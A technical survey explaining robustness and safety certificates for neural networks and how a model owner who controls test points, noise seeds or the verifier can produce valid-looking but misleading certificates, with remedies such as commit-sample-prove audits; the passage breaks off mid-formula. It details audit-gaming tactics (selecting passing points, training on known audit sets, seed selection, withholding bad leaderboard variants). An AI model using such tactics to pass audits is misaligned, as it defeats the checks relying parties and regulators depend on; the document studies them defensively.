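# Robustness and safety certificates when the model owner controls the test points, the randomness or the verifier

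## What a certificate states and which steps produce it

A neural network that classifies images or patient records can change its answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences since the early 2010s, but stronger attacks later broke a good number of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The issuer of a robustness certificate instead offers a proof, or a statistical bound with a known error rate, that no input within a stated distance of a given one can change the answer, whatever attack someone invents later. Safety certificates extend the idea to other properties, such as an output that must stay within a permitted range.

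Three parties have a stake in a certificate. The applicant is the model owner or developer who seeks it and may be dishonest. The auditor checks or issues it on behalf of others. The relying party, such as a customer or a regulator, acts on it without redoing the work. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, the applicant, that trains a model to predict patients' risk from their reported symptoms. Anyone considering deploying the model is a relying party, and wants to know that a typo or a synonym in the symptoms will not change the predicted risk. The hospital has a legitimate reason to keep the model's weights private, because they can leak health information about the patients in the training data.

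### Local robustness and what a verifier does

Most certificates start from local robustness, the property that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. For a model f, an input x₀ and a distance ε, it reads:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: f(x) = f(x₀)

The inputs x that meet the condition form a ball around x₀, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps, the full range, in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. Testing cannot establish a statement about every input in the ball, because the ball holds far more inputs than anyone could run.

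A verifier is software that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard interface. The verifier receives a network file, a property file and a time limit. The property file sets the allowed range of each input and defines a bad output, such as a wrong class scoring at least as high as the right one. The verifier looks for an input within those ranges that produces the bad output. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. It may also run out of time or give up, which leaves the property undecided.

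Many verifiers use bounds to cover infinitely many inputs at once. The CROWN algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues build on, fits one straight line above and one below each nonlinear function in the network, over the range of inputs that function can receive. It then carries these linear bounds back through the layers to the network's input, where the worst case over the ball is easy to compute. If the wrong class cannot score higher than the right one even under these pessimistic bounds, the property also holds for the real network. The bounds are often too loose to show whether the property holds, so tools such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, split the problem into cases and tighten the bounds in each.

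A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a robustness certificate as sound but not necessarily complete, so a failure to certify does not prove that the model is vulnerable.

An outsider can check a verifier's "violated" answer more easily than its "holds" answer. Anyone with the network can run the counterexample and see the wrong output. A "holds" answer usually comes without evidence, unless the tool also writes out a proof tree, a record of its case splits that another program can follow. The competition rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

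The network in the proof can also differ from the network in use. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, although deployed networks run in finite-precision arithmetic. They also designed the property file not to refer to a particular model file. This is convenient when a developer re-exports a model, but a record of the property alone does not show which model passed.

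### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers need the model's weights and have trouble with very large networks, whereas randomized smoothing only requires running the model. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. At a point x, g returns the class that f returns most often on copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues certify g at x as follows.

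1. Choose the leading class. Draw a small batch of noisy copies of x (they used 100), run f on them and take the most frequent class.
2. Count votes. Draw a new and much larger batch of n copies (they used 100,000) and count how often f returns that class.
3. Take a lower bound. From the count, compute a number p that lies at or below the class's true vote share, except with probability α. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution.
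4. Report or abstain. If p is above one half, report the class and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

The first batch is kept separate because the class that leads it may do so partly by luck, so its count in that batch tends to be too high. Counting again in a fresh batch removes that bias.

The radius formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies move with it and the class may lose votes. Of all classifiers that give the class a share of at least p at x, the one that leaves it the smallest share after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and that share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot justify any larger radius.

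With n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and a unanimous vote, the bound p is the value of q at which qⁿ = α, because a unanimous vote would have probability qⁿ if the true share were q. That gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.81σ, the largest radius any input can get with these settings, even if f returns the same class everywhere. This limit affects the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With σ = 0.25 the limit is about 0.95, and no image passed at radius 1.0, whereas with σ = 0.5, 37% passed at that radius. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. If 1,000 of the 100,000 votes go to other classes, p drops to about 0.989 and R to about 2.29σ, so losing 1% of the votes reduces the radius by about 40%.

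The certificate covers g, so it does not protect a relying party who queries f without the noise. α describes the procedure, not the particular run in the report. At any given point, at most one in a thousand honest runs returns a radius that is too large. This guarantee does not hold if an applicant runs the procedure under many seeds (the numbers from which a pseudo-random generator derives its output) and reports only a favourable run, a practice called seed selection.

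The method requires a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a lighter setting of 2,000 model runs per image and certified 70% of ImageNet images at the small radius of 0.14. The amount of computation is one reason an auditor may prefer to let the applicant do the sampling.

### Three claims under one word

"Certified" can refer to one input, to a list of inputs or to the population from which the inputs came.

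A point claim is the formula above for one x₀ and one ε. It holds regardless of where x₀ came from, but a hospital can't use it to conclude anything about the next patient.

A list claim is usually a figure for certified accuracy, the share of test points at which the model is both correct and certified robust at a stated radius. With smoothing, every entry on the list has its own chance α of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues speak of approximate certified accuracy. They also show how to correct for this. If Y of m points pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true figure for the list is at least

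(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

The ImageNet result at radius 0.5 was 49% on 500 images. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the formula lowers this to about 48%. The correction is small, but it assumes that the noise was sampled honestly in every run.

A relying party mostly wants a population claim, which covers inputs that nobody has tested yet. Such a claim needs an extra statistical step, which *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) sets out using Hoeffding's inequality. If s of m points hold a certificate, then with confidence 1 − ψ the certified share of the population is at least s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)). (That paper certifies against random perturbations, not worst-case ones, but the step from sample to population is the same.) At 95% confidence, this lower bound is about 6 percentage points below the sample share with 500 test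 points and 1.4 points below it with 10,000. The bound holds only if the points are independent draws from the population and the model does not depend on them. A list of public benchmark images that the developer has used for years meets neither condition, even if every entry is correct.

Zargarbashi and colleagues make a different kind of claim about a population of inputs. They replace the smoothing certificate with a rule that needs less compute, and they tune the rule on a set of calibration inputs. The guarantee is marginal. Averaged over future inputs, the rule approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped in at most a chosen fraction of cases, but this guarantees nothing about any particular input or subgroup. On ImageNet, the rule cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one and approved 56% of images, compared with the 70% that smoothing certified.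 The calibration inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and they must be separate from the training data for the guarantee to cover unseen inputs.

### What users expect and what the proof covers

In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to take "certified" to mean "secure", as a reader probably will, and that current certificates may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, but does not show that the prediction is right or that the input is clean. A classifier that gives every input the same class would pass at every point, and an adversarial example can itself be at the center of a ball in which the wrong prediction does not change.

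They also stress that a certificate in one norm gives limited protection in another and almost none against rotations or shifts of an image. Their conversion rule turns an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 into a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0013 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates. This is a third of one brightness step, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change every pixel by one step.

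Certified accuracy partly answers this criticism, because it counts only points at which the model is also correct. But computing it requires the true labels, which a relying party does not have for new inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use for certificates on attacked inputs that this criticism does not rule out. If an attacker can move an input by at most r, and the input that arrives has a certificate at radius r, then the original input lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within the bound, but doubt whether a deployer ever knows that. It seems fair to read a certificate as protection against a stated kind of interference, but not as evidence of quality beyond that. These limits apply even when everyone involved in issuing the certificate is honest.

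### Who controls which step

Producing a certificate requires a series of choices. The table shows the usual arrangement when the applicant produces the certificate and gives the result to an auditor or directly to customers.

| Step | Choices | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, weights, file version | Applicant |
| Property and radius | Behaviour that counts as a violation, norm, ε | Applicant, or applicant and auditor together |
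| Test points | Which inputs and how many | Applicant, or the auditor with the applicant's prior knowledge |
| Seed and noise (smoothing only) | Generator, seed, σ, n, α | Applicant |
| Verifier build and settings | Version, numerical precision, time limit | Applicant |
| Report | Which runs and results to include | Applicant |

Control is even more concentrated in research papers. Cohen and colleagues trained the models, picked the 500 ImageNet images, drew the noise and reported the results themselves. That is normal in a paper, and they released their code so that others could repeat the work. A relying party who has only a report on a model with secret weights cannot repeat it.

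The verification competition divides the same steps among different roles. According to Ladner and colleagues, benchmark proposers supply the networks, properties and time limits. Tool authors choose their own tools' settings, and the organisers run everything on rented cloud machines and recheck the counterexamples with a fixed version of the reference software. Competitors still have some influence, because a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it.

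Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company auditing another company's commercial model typically discloses the test data to the model's provider, and that nothing forces the provider to finish the model before seeing the data.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools can take some of these choices out of the applicant's hands, or at least make later changes visible.

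A commitment is a value that fixes a model or a number without revealing it. The applicant computes the commitment from the model and a random string, then gives the commitment to the auditor. It must be hiding, meaning it discloses nothing about the model, and binding, meaning the applicant cannot later produce a different model that fits the same value. The random string is needed for hiding because, without it, anyone with a guess about the model could compute the value for that guess and compare it with the commitment.

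A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the protocol of Zhong and colleagues, the applicant and the auditor first agree on the input, the radius, the architecture and the robustness claim. The applicant then runs the bound computation on weights that only the applicant can see, and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy the claim. The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest applicant with a true statement always succeeds, and sound, meaning that no applicant with realistic computing power can get a false statement accepted.

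Luck and colleagues describe how the tools work together for an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. The insurer commits to the model and proves to the auditor that it passes the test. Each later decision comes to the customer with a proof that the committed model produced it, so the insurer cannot pass the audit with one model and serve customers with another.

Even so, the certificate may give little assurance, because the soundness theorem for each method in this section depends on people following steps such as drawing fresh noise, picking the test points without regard to the model, or running an unaltered verifier. A method that is sound when everyone follows it may be unsound when the applicant controls one of its inputs. The theorem is still true, but one of its premises has failed, and the report looks the same as if that premise had held.

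Cryptography alone does not fix this. Luck and colleagues distinguish a predicate f, which the auditor checks on one fixed test set, from a property F, which concerns fresh data from the same population. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof applies to a fixed statement, which includes the test set. An applicant who knew the test set before committing to a model can therefore give a valid proof of f for a model that lacks F.

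## Certificates on test points the applicant chose or knew in advance

A point claim holds no matter where its input came from, so an applicant can submit only true certificates and still mislead a relying party about all other inputs. This can happen when the applicant chooses the test points, knows them before the model is final, or learns them over repeated audits.

### Choosing the points

Suppose a verifier can certify a model at 70% of the inputs that the model will receive in use. The applicant runs the verifier on 10,000 inputs, about 7,000 pass, and the applicant submits 1,000 of those. The reported certification rate is 100%. An auditor who repeats all 1,000 verifications will find no mistake, because every certificate is true. The figure is wrong only if someone takes it as the rate for all inputs the model will receive. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this sample, because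 the applicant drew only from inputs that had already passed. Applying it anyway gives a lower bound of 95.7% at 95% confidence, which is about 26 percentage points above the true rate.

The auditor can't tell from a list of passes how many inputs the applicant tried. If the applicant had picked the 10,000 inputs at random and reported all of them, the same inequality would have given a lower bound of 68.6%. A weaker model only makes the search longer. Collecting 1,000 passes takes about 10,000 attempts if the verifier can certify 10% of inputs, and about 100,000 if it can certify 1%. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. At that rate, 10,000 attempts take about 13 days of computing, which is not much of an obstacle for a company that wants a certificate.

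An applicant can also select test points less blatantly, by leaving some out of the dataset. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the number of certifiably robust inputs divided by the number of inputs in the dataset, so whoever chooses the dataset determines the denominator. If 700 of 1,000 random inputs pass, 100 yield a counterexample and 200 run out of time, the certified share is 70%. Leaving out the 200 undecided inputs raises it to 87.5%. An applicant might do this in good faith, or might drop blurred images as unsuitable after seeing that they fail.

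Selective reporting happens in AI evaluation, though the best-documented case involves selecting models rather than test points. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes between answers from two anonymous chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test many variants privately and withhold the scores they did not like. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Here too, readers of the published score did not know how many attempts had been made. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

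### Knowing the points before the model is final

Even if an auditor draws the test points at random, the results may not support a claim about the population if the applicant sees the points while the model can still change. The applicant may add them to the training data.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how far robustness on training points can differ from robustness elsewhere, with no dishonest party involved. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, in which the output scores cannot move further than the input does. These networks are easy to certify because, if the score of the right class leads all others by more than √2 · ε, no change of size ε can alter the prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of their networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at radius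 1, but did much worse on unseen images at every radius. To overfit this much, they trained for 3,000 passes through the data and switched off the usual random cropping and flipping of images. Another network, which they trained to do well on unseen images, reached 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.14.

They also prove that the gap can be close to the worst possible. In their example, each input consists of many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label also depends on the large coordinates, but through an arbitrary rule, so knowing the labels for some combinations doesn't help predict the others. An attacker can erase the tiny coordinate, so a robust classifier must rely on the large ones. The training set covers at most one combination in 64. A model can be robust on those combinations, but under attack it can only guess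 on the rest. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because a classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is always right when no one alters that coordinate. Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 also has directions that are useful for ordinary classification but too faint for robust classification.

The statistics explain why the order of events matters so much. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a version of Hoeffding's inequality that covers several models at once. Take k models, fixed without reference to a random sample of n points. The probability that any of them scores more than ε higher or lower on the sample than on the population is at most

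2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 test points and one model, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the applicant tests 27 models on the same points and submits the best, the margin grows to 5.9 points. An auditor who knows about all 27 can make this correction. But if the applicant trains on the test points, the correction has to count every model that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The margin is then far above 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing.

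### Learning the points through repeated audits

Repeated scoring can reveal information about a hidden test set. Blum and Hardt study competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit predictions and receive a score each time. Contestants can use earlier scores to choose each submission. Their models then depend on the sample, and the bound above no longer applies. According to Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, k accuracy scores on n points allow a worst-case bias proportional to √(k/n) with two classes, and less with many classes. For 100 scores on 10,000 points, √(k/n) is 0.1, so the bias can be on the order of 10 percentage points, whereas a margin of 2 points would be enough for 100 models fixed in advance.

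Blum and Hardt propose a scoring rule that reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than with its square root.

Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That is reassuring about honest developers, but probably less so about audits. Contestants gained nothing by fitting the public test set because the final ranking used a separate one, whereas an applicant gains by fitting a reused set if the certificate depends only on that set.

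Audits also usually show the applicant the test points as well as a score, so the applicant knows all the points if a second audit reuses them. Luck and colleagues report that their attacks on accuracy and fairness audits worked even when the applicant had seen only a small fraction of the data. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set or reuses one that the applicant has largely learned.

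### Why a sound proof of f does not give F

The distinction that Luck and colleagues draw between the predicate f and the property F makes the problem precise. They define f for accuracy, fairness and correct training. A version for robustness, with a model h, a set of points S, a radius r and a threshold t, would read:

f(h, S) = 1 if h is correct and certified at radius r on at least a share t of the points in S

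F(h) = 1 if Pr[f(h, S′) = 1] > p, where S′ is a fresh sample from the population

Here p is the probability with which the model should pass a new test. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) defines robustness directly at the level of the population: the network must be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it will actually receive. (There ε is a probability and not a distance.)

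A zero-knowledge proof of f establishes that the secret model matches the commitment and that f(h, S) = 1. That statement doesn't involve the population. If f(h, S) = 1 but F(h) = 0, the statement is still true, so the auditor should accept the proof under the protocol's rules, and using a stronger proof system would not change that.

Luck and colleagues describe this as a game. Someone draws the audit set at random from the population and hands it to the applicant, who then produces a model. The applicant wins if the model passes f, fails F and serves the applicant's own purpose, such as denying more than 90% of insurance claims. Luck and colleagues assume the check of f is perfect, so a win cannot come from a flaw in the cryptography. If the applicant must commit to the model before the auditor draws the audit set, the model cannot depend on that set, and the bound for a single fixed model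 applies again.

The cryptography still prevents other kinds of cheating. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who recognises the audit queries can pass a fairness audit by falsifying only a few answers. A commitment and a proof for each answer prevent this, but they do not restrict how the applicant produced the committed model.

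The gap can be very large. Luck and colleagues obtained models with over 99% accuracy on an audit set known in advance and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Their main experiments used decision trees, for which they also prove that the method works. Their results for neural networks are preliminary and show a smaller gap. On census data about employment, the networks averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data. None of these experiments certified robustness to adversarial examples, so the closest evidence on robustness is the overfitting that Prach and Lampert observed.

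Two obvious safeguards did not help. The first is an additional proof that the applicant ran the training algorithm correctly, which leaves the gap open because the applicant also supplies the training data. The second is a statistical test of whether the training data and the audit data come from the same population. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spread. Neither flagged any of the manipulated training sets, even though such tests flag about one honest dataset in twenty at the 5% significance level used. Luck and colleagues think other tests are unlikely to do better, but they leave the question open.

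### Nine published protocols

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published protocols for auditing secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Four of the nine certify accuracy. Three certify group fairness, which compares how a model treats different groups of people, and one certifies individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike. The ninth certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can influence the trained model.

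| Protocol | Property | Data behind the audit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, ezDPS and a protocol for decision trees | Accuracy | Designers allow for public datasets and set no rule on timing | Vulnerable if the data are public |
| Confidential-PROFITT, P2NIA | Group fairness | Applicant supplies the data | Vulnerable |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | No audit set; applicant supplies the training data | Vulnerable |
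| Protocol with cash deposits for neural networks | Accuracy | Client reveals the test set after the applicant commits to the model | Resilient |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Each customer's own input | Resilient |
| OATH | Group fairness | A calibration set, then customers' queries | Resilient |

The most important check for protocols that use an audit set was whether the applicant had to fix the model before seeing the data. Only the protocol with cash deposits passes for that reason. The applicant commits to a model and the client commits to a test set, so neither can adapt their choice to the other's. Both then pay a deposit, and the client reveals the test set. The applicant loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy.

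FairProof and OATH are resilient because they check the model on inputs that customers send during use. FairProof therefore offers no guarantee before deployment, and the first stage of OATH is open to the same manipulation if the applicant supplies the calibration set. Even the resilient protocols prove something only about the data they have checked. None gives a statistical bound for the population, although Luck and colleagues think someone could derive one.

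Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier constructions are not technically incorrect and that the proofs establish what their designers define. That may still be less than an auditor needs. Some of the ratings depend on how one reads the original papers. The three accuracy protocols in the first row would be safe with a suitable rule about timing, and at least two of them would need no other change. Confidential-PROFITT states openly that it assumes honest training data. The review does not cover the robustness protocol of Zhong and colleagues, in which both sides agree on the input before the proof, but the same question about timing arises there.

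### Certified accuracy without confidence intervals

A published certified accuracy is often hard to interpret as a claim about the population, even when nobody selects the test points or trains on them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness and found that none gave confidence intervals. The papers' largest improvements ranged from 2 to just under 10 percentage points.

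Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to see how much such figures vary by chance. The networks differed only in their training seed, and their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the networks were certifiable on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. On a second dataset, of Martian surface images that may show frost, the standard deviation reached 12 points.

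Each certificate concerns one particular network, so this variation does not make any certificate false. But two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and an applicant who knows the test points can train several networks and keep the one that does best on them. To test whether that advantage carries over to other points, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius, so networks that did better on one half generally did better on the other. For the Martian images it fell as low as 0.31, though some of that drop may be chance, since there were ten networks and 50 images in each half.

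Testing on few points also adds uncertainty. With 100 independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a network is certified on 54 of them, we can therefore conclude only that it would be certified on at least about 40% of the population of inputs. Le and Cao used the first 100 images of each test set, which is common and convenient but is not a random draw.

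## Drawing the test points after the model is fixed

An applicant cannot fit a model to test points that nobody has drawn yet. Luck and colleagues build their remedy on this order of events and call it commit-sample-prove:

1. Commit. The applicant sends the auditor a commitment to the model.
2. Sample. The auditor draws n points independently from the population and sends them to the applicant.
3. Prove. The applicant gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes a stated test on exactly these points, and the auditor accepts or rejects it.

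According to Luck and colleagues, the last step needs no new cryptography, because zkCNN and the protocol for decision trees can provide the proof. If the applicant publishes the model's weights before the draw, neither a commitment nor a secret proof is needed.

### Guarantees and error rates

Luck and colleagues prove that the protocol is zero-knowledge, so an auditor who follows it learns only that the model passed. They also prove three properties that protect the two sides from a wrong result:

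- Completeness: an honest applicant whose model has the required property in the population passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: no applicant with realistic computing power can change the model after committing to it.
- Relaxed soundness: an applicant whose model lacks even a slightly weaker version of the property fails, except with a small probability.

Soundness has to be relaxed because a finite sample cannot separate a model with 5.0% errors from one with 5.1%. For accuracy, let t be the highest population error rate the auditor wants to allow, and let δ be a margin. The model passes if its error on the n points is at most t + δ. A pass shows that its true error is at most t + 2δ.

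A model with a true error above t + 2δ can pass only if its error on the sample is at least δ too low, and a model with a true error of at most t can fail only if its error on the sample is more than δ too high. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of either deviation.

To derive the limit, let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets point i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the true error. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

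Pr[(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n − μ ≥ δ] ≤ exp(−λnδ) · E[exp(λ(X₁ − μ))] · … · E[exp(λ(Xₙ − μ))].

Each expectation is at most exp(λ²/8), because Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The right side is then at most exp(−λnδ + nλ²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4δ, where it equals exp(−2nδ²). The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, so the probability of a deviation of at least δ either way is at most

2 · exp(−2nδ²).

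The first line of this derivation splits the expectation into n separate factors, which requires the Xᵢ to be independent. If the applicant picks the model after seeing the points, every Xᵢ depends on all the points through the model, and the split is no longer valid.

Luck and colleagues suggest either 10,000 points with δ = 0.02 or 40,000 points with δ = 0.01. In both cases 2nδ² = 8, and the bound is about 0.07%. If the auditor wants at most 5% errors and uses 10,000 points, the pass mark is 7%. A model with a true error of 5% or less almost always passes, one with more than 9% almost always fails, and one in between may pass or fail. With 1,000 points, keeping the same bound requires a margin of 6.3 percentage points, and a pass shows only that the true error is below about 18%.

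The soundness proof also has to account for the fact that several models may fit the same ordinary commitment, even though nobody can find two of them in practice. Luck and colleagues imagine that the auditor could rewind the applicant to the moment after the commitment and send a different random sample. If the applicant then used a different model, it would have opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out. The applicant must therefore use the same model for both samples, so the model can't depend on either.

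### From accuracy to certified accuracy

Luck and colleagues derive the bound for accuracy and for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares how often two groups receive a positive decision. They do not cover robustness, so the extension to certified accuracy that follows is not theirs. It is short because each point again scores 0 or 1.

A point scores 1 if the committed model classifies it correctly and the verifier certifies it at radius r, and 0 otherwise. If the auditor wants a certified accuracy of a in the population, the pass mark on the sample is a − δ. A pass shows that certified accuracy in the population is at least a − 2δ, with the same error probability as before. For a hospital with a target of 70%, 10,000 patient records and δ = 0.02, the pass mark is 68%. If the model passes, a relying party may conclude that its certified accuracy in the population is at least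 66%.

The applicant may even adjust the verifier after seeing the points, for example by giving it more time on hard cases. A sound verifier certifies only true statements, so the number of certified points can't exceed the number at which the model is correct and robust. Adjusting the verifier doesn't change that second number, which depends only on the model and the points, so a pass still gives a valid lower bound on the share of the population at which the model is correct and robust.

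Randomized smoothing does not allow the same freedom, because the model owner could then select seeds. Even with one honest run per point, smoothing's error rate α lowers the concluded percentage by up to α, which is 0.1 percentage points at α = 0.001.

Computing time may be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet, certifying 40,000 points would take 51 days, not counting the time needed to produce a cryptographic proof.

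### Repeated attempts and reused points

The test points must be independent of the model when the applicant commits to it, but they don't have to stay secret afterwards. The applicant sees them to compute the proof, and the auditor can then publish them without weakening the certificate, because the committed model can no longer change. Any later model could depend on them, however, so it needs new points. A company that certifies a new version every month with 10,000 points each time needs 120,000 new points a year.

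Even with fresh points, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model passes. Each audit of a bad model passes it with a probability of up to 0.07%. By the union bound, which adds up these probabilities, the chance that at least one bad model passes in 100 attempts is up to about 7%. An auditor who counts the attempts can bring the overall error back to 0.07% by using about 15,800 points per audit instead of 10,000. This correction fails if the applicant has already tried other auditors and doesn't disclose it.

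The figure of 7% also applies to 100 attempts on the same 10,000 points, as long as the applicant fixed all 100 models in advance. In practice, applicants may use each result to choose the next model. They must at least not see the points. Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. If the method has to withstand dishonest parties, it can require up to 550 gigabytes of communication and 657 seconds per example on small datasets, according to figures cited by Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

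Suppose the points do stay hidden and the applicant learns only "pass" or "fail". The following count is again an application of the bound, not a published result about audits. The applicant's plan is a tree of models with a branch for each verdict, such as "submit this model first, that one if it fails, and a third if it passes". The plan itself does not depend on the hidden points, so the union bound can cover every model in the tree.

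If the audits end at the first pass, the applicant continues only after a failure, so the tree is a single line of 100 models and the verdicts do not increase the 7%. If the applicant continues after a pass, for example to certify updates, the tree can contain 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 models. The table shows the effect on an audit with an overall error probability of 0.07%.

| Use of the hidden points | Models in the bound | Margin δ with 10,000 points | Points needed for δ = 0.02 |
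|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1 | 2.0 percentage points | 10,000 |
| Up to 100 audits, ending at the first pass | 100 | 2.5 percentage points | 15,800 |
| 100 audits, continuing after a pass | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 6.2 percentage points | 97,000 |

The last row requires many points, but drawing new ones for each of 100 audits would take about 1.6 million in total at the same overall error. A hidden test set can therefore save a lot of data, provided that it stays hidden. Reporting exact scores would undo much of the saving, because each score can take thousands of values and the tree gets a branch for every one. Blum and Hardt's scoring rule limits this by changing the score only after a clear improvement, so the score reveals very little.

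### A client's own points, with deposits at stake

In Kang and colleagues' protocol with cash deposits, the fresh points come from a client considering buying a model, or access to one, rather than from the auditor. Each side deposits slightly more than twice the cost of collecting the test set. Once both sides have committed and the client has revealed the points, the applicant either withdraws or proves the model's outputs on them. The client pays twice the cost of the proofs if the accuracy reaches the target, and otherwise receives the applicant's deposit.

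The right to withdraw protects honest applicants from a client who could assemble unfairly hard examples to collect the deposit. The applicant can first run the model on the examples and withdraw if it would fail, and the client then pays for that computing. The same right helps an applicant with a weak model, who can reject an unfavourable test set and try again elsewhere. Kang and colleagues require a large additional stake for every model, mainly to stop one provider from posing as many. An auditor who relied on such tests would also have to count withdrawals as attempts.

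Kang and colleagues estimate that checking a small image classifier's accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 600 test points and costs about $100. Checking it to within 1 percentage point at the same confidence takes 14,979 test points and costs about $2,500. The printed version of Hoeffding's inequality contains an error, but these sample sizes fit the correct version. The figures hold only if the client draws the points at random, which the scheme doesn't enforce. This need not worry a client who wants to know how the model performs on the client's own data. Other relying parties learn less, because they can't tell how the client chose the points or whether the client and the applicant worked together.

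### Points from live use

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a group-fairness protocol that collects points from customers' queries. Customers can send queries once the applicant has committed to the model and passed the first stage on the calibration set. For each query, the applicant returns a signed answer, and the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. This takes about a quarter of a second and reveals neither the query nor the answer to the auditor.

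In the audit, the applicant commits to the record of queries and answers and proves that the gap between two groups is small enough across the whole record. The record could be false, so the auditor picks ν queries at random from each group. For each query, the applicant must prove that the answer came from the committed model and that the entry matches the customer's commitment. Here, too, the auditor draws the sample only after the applicant has committed.

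If cheating shifts the measured fairness gap by ε, the probability of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

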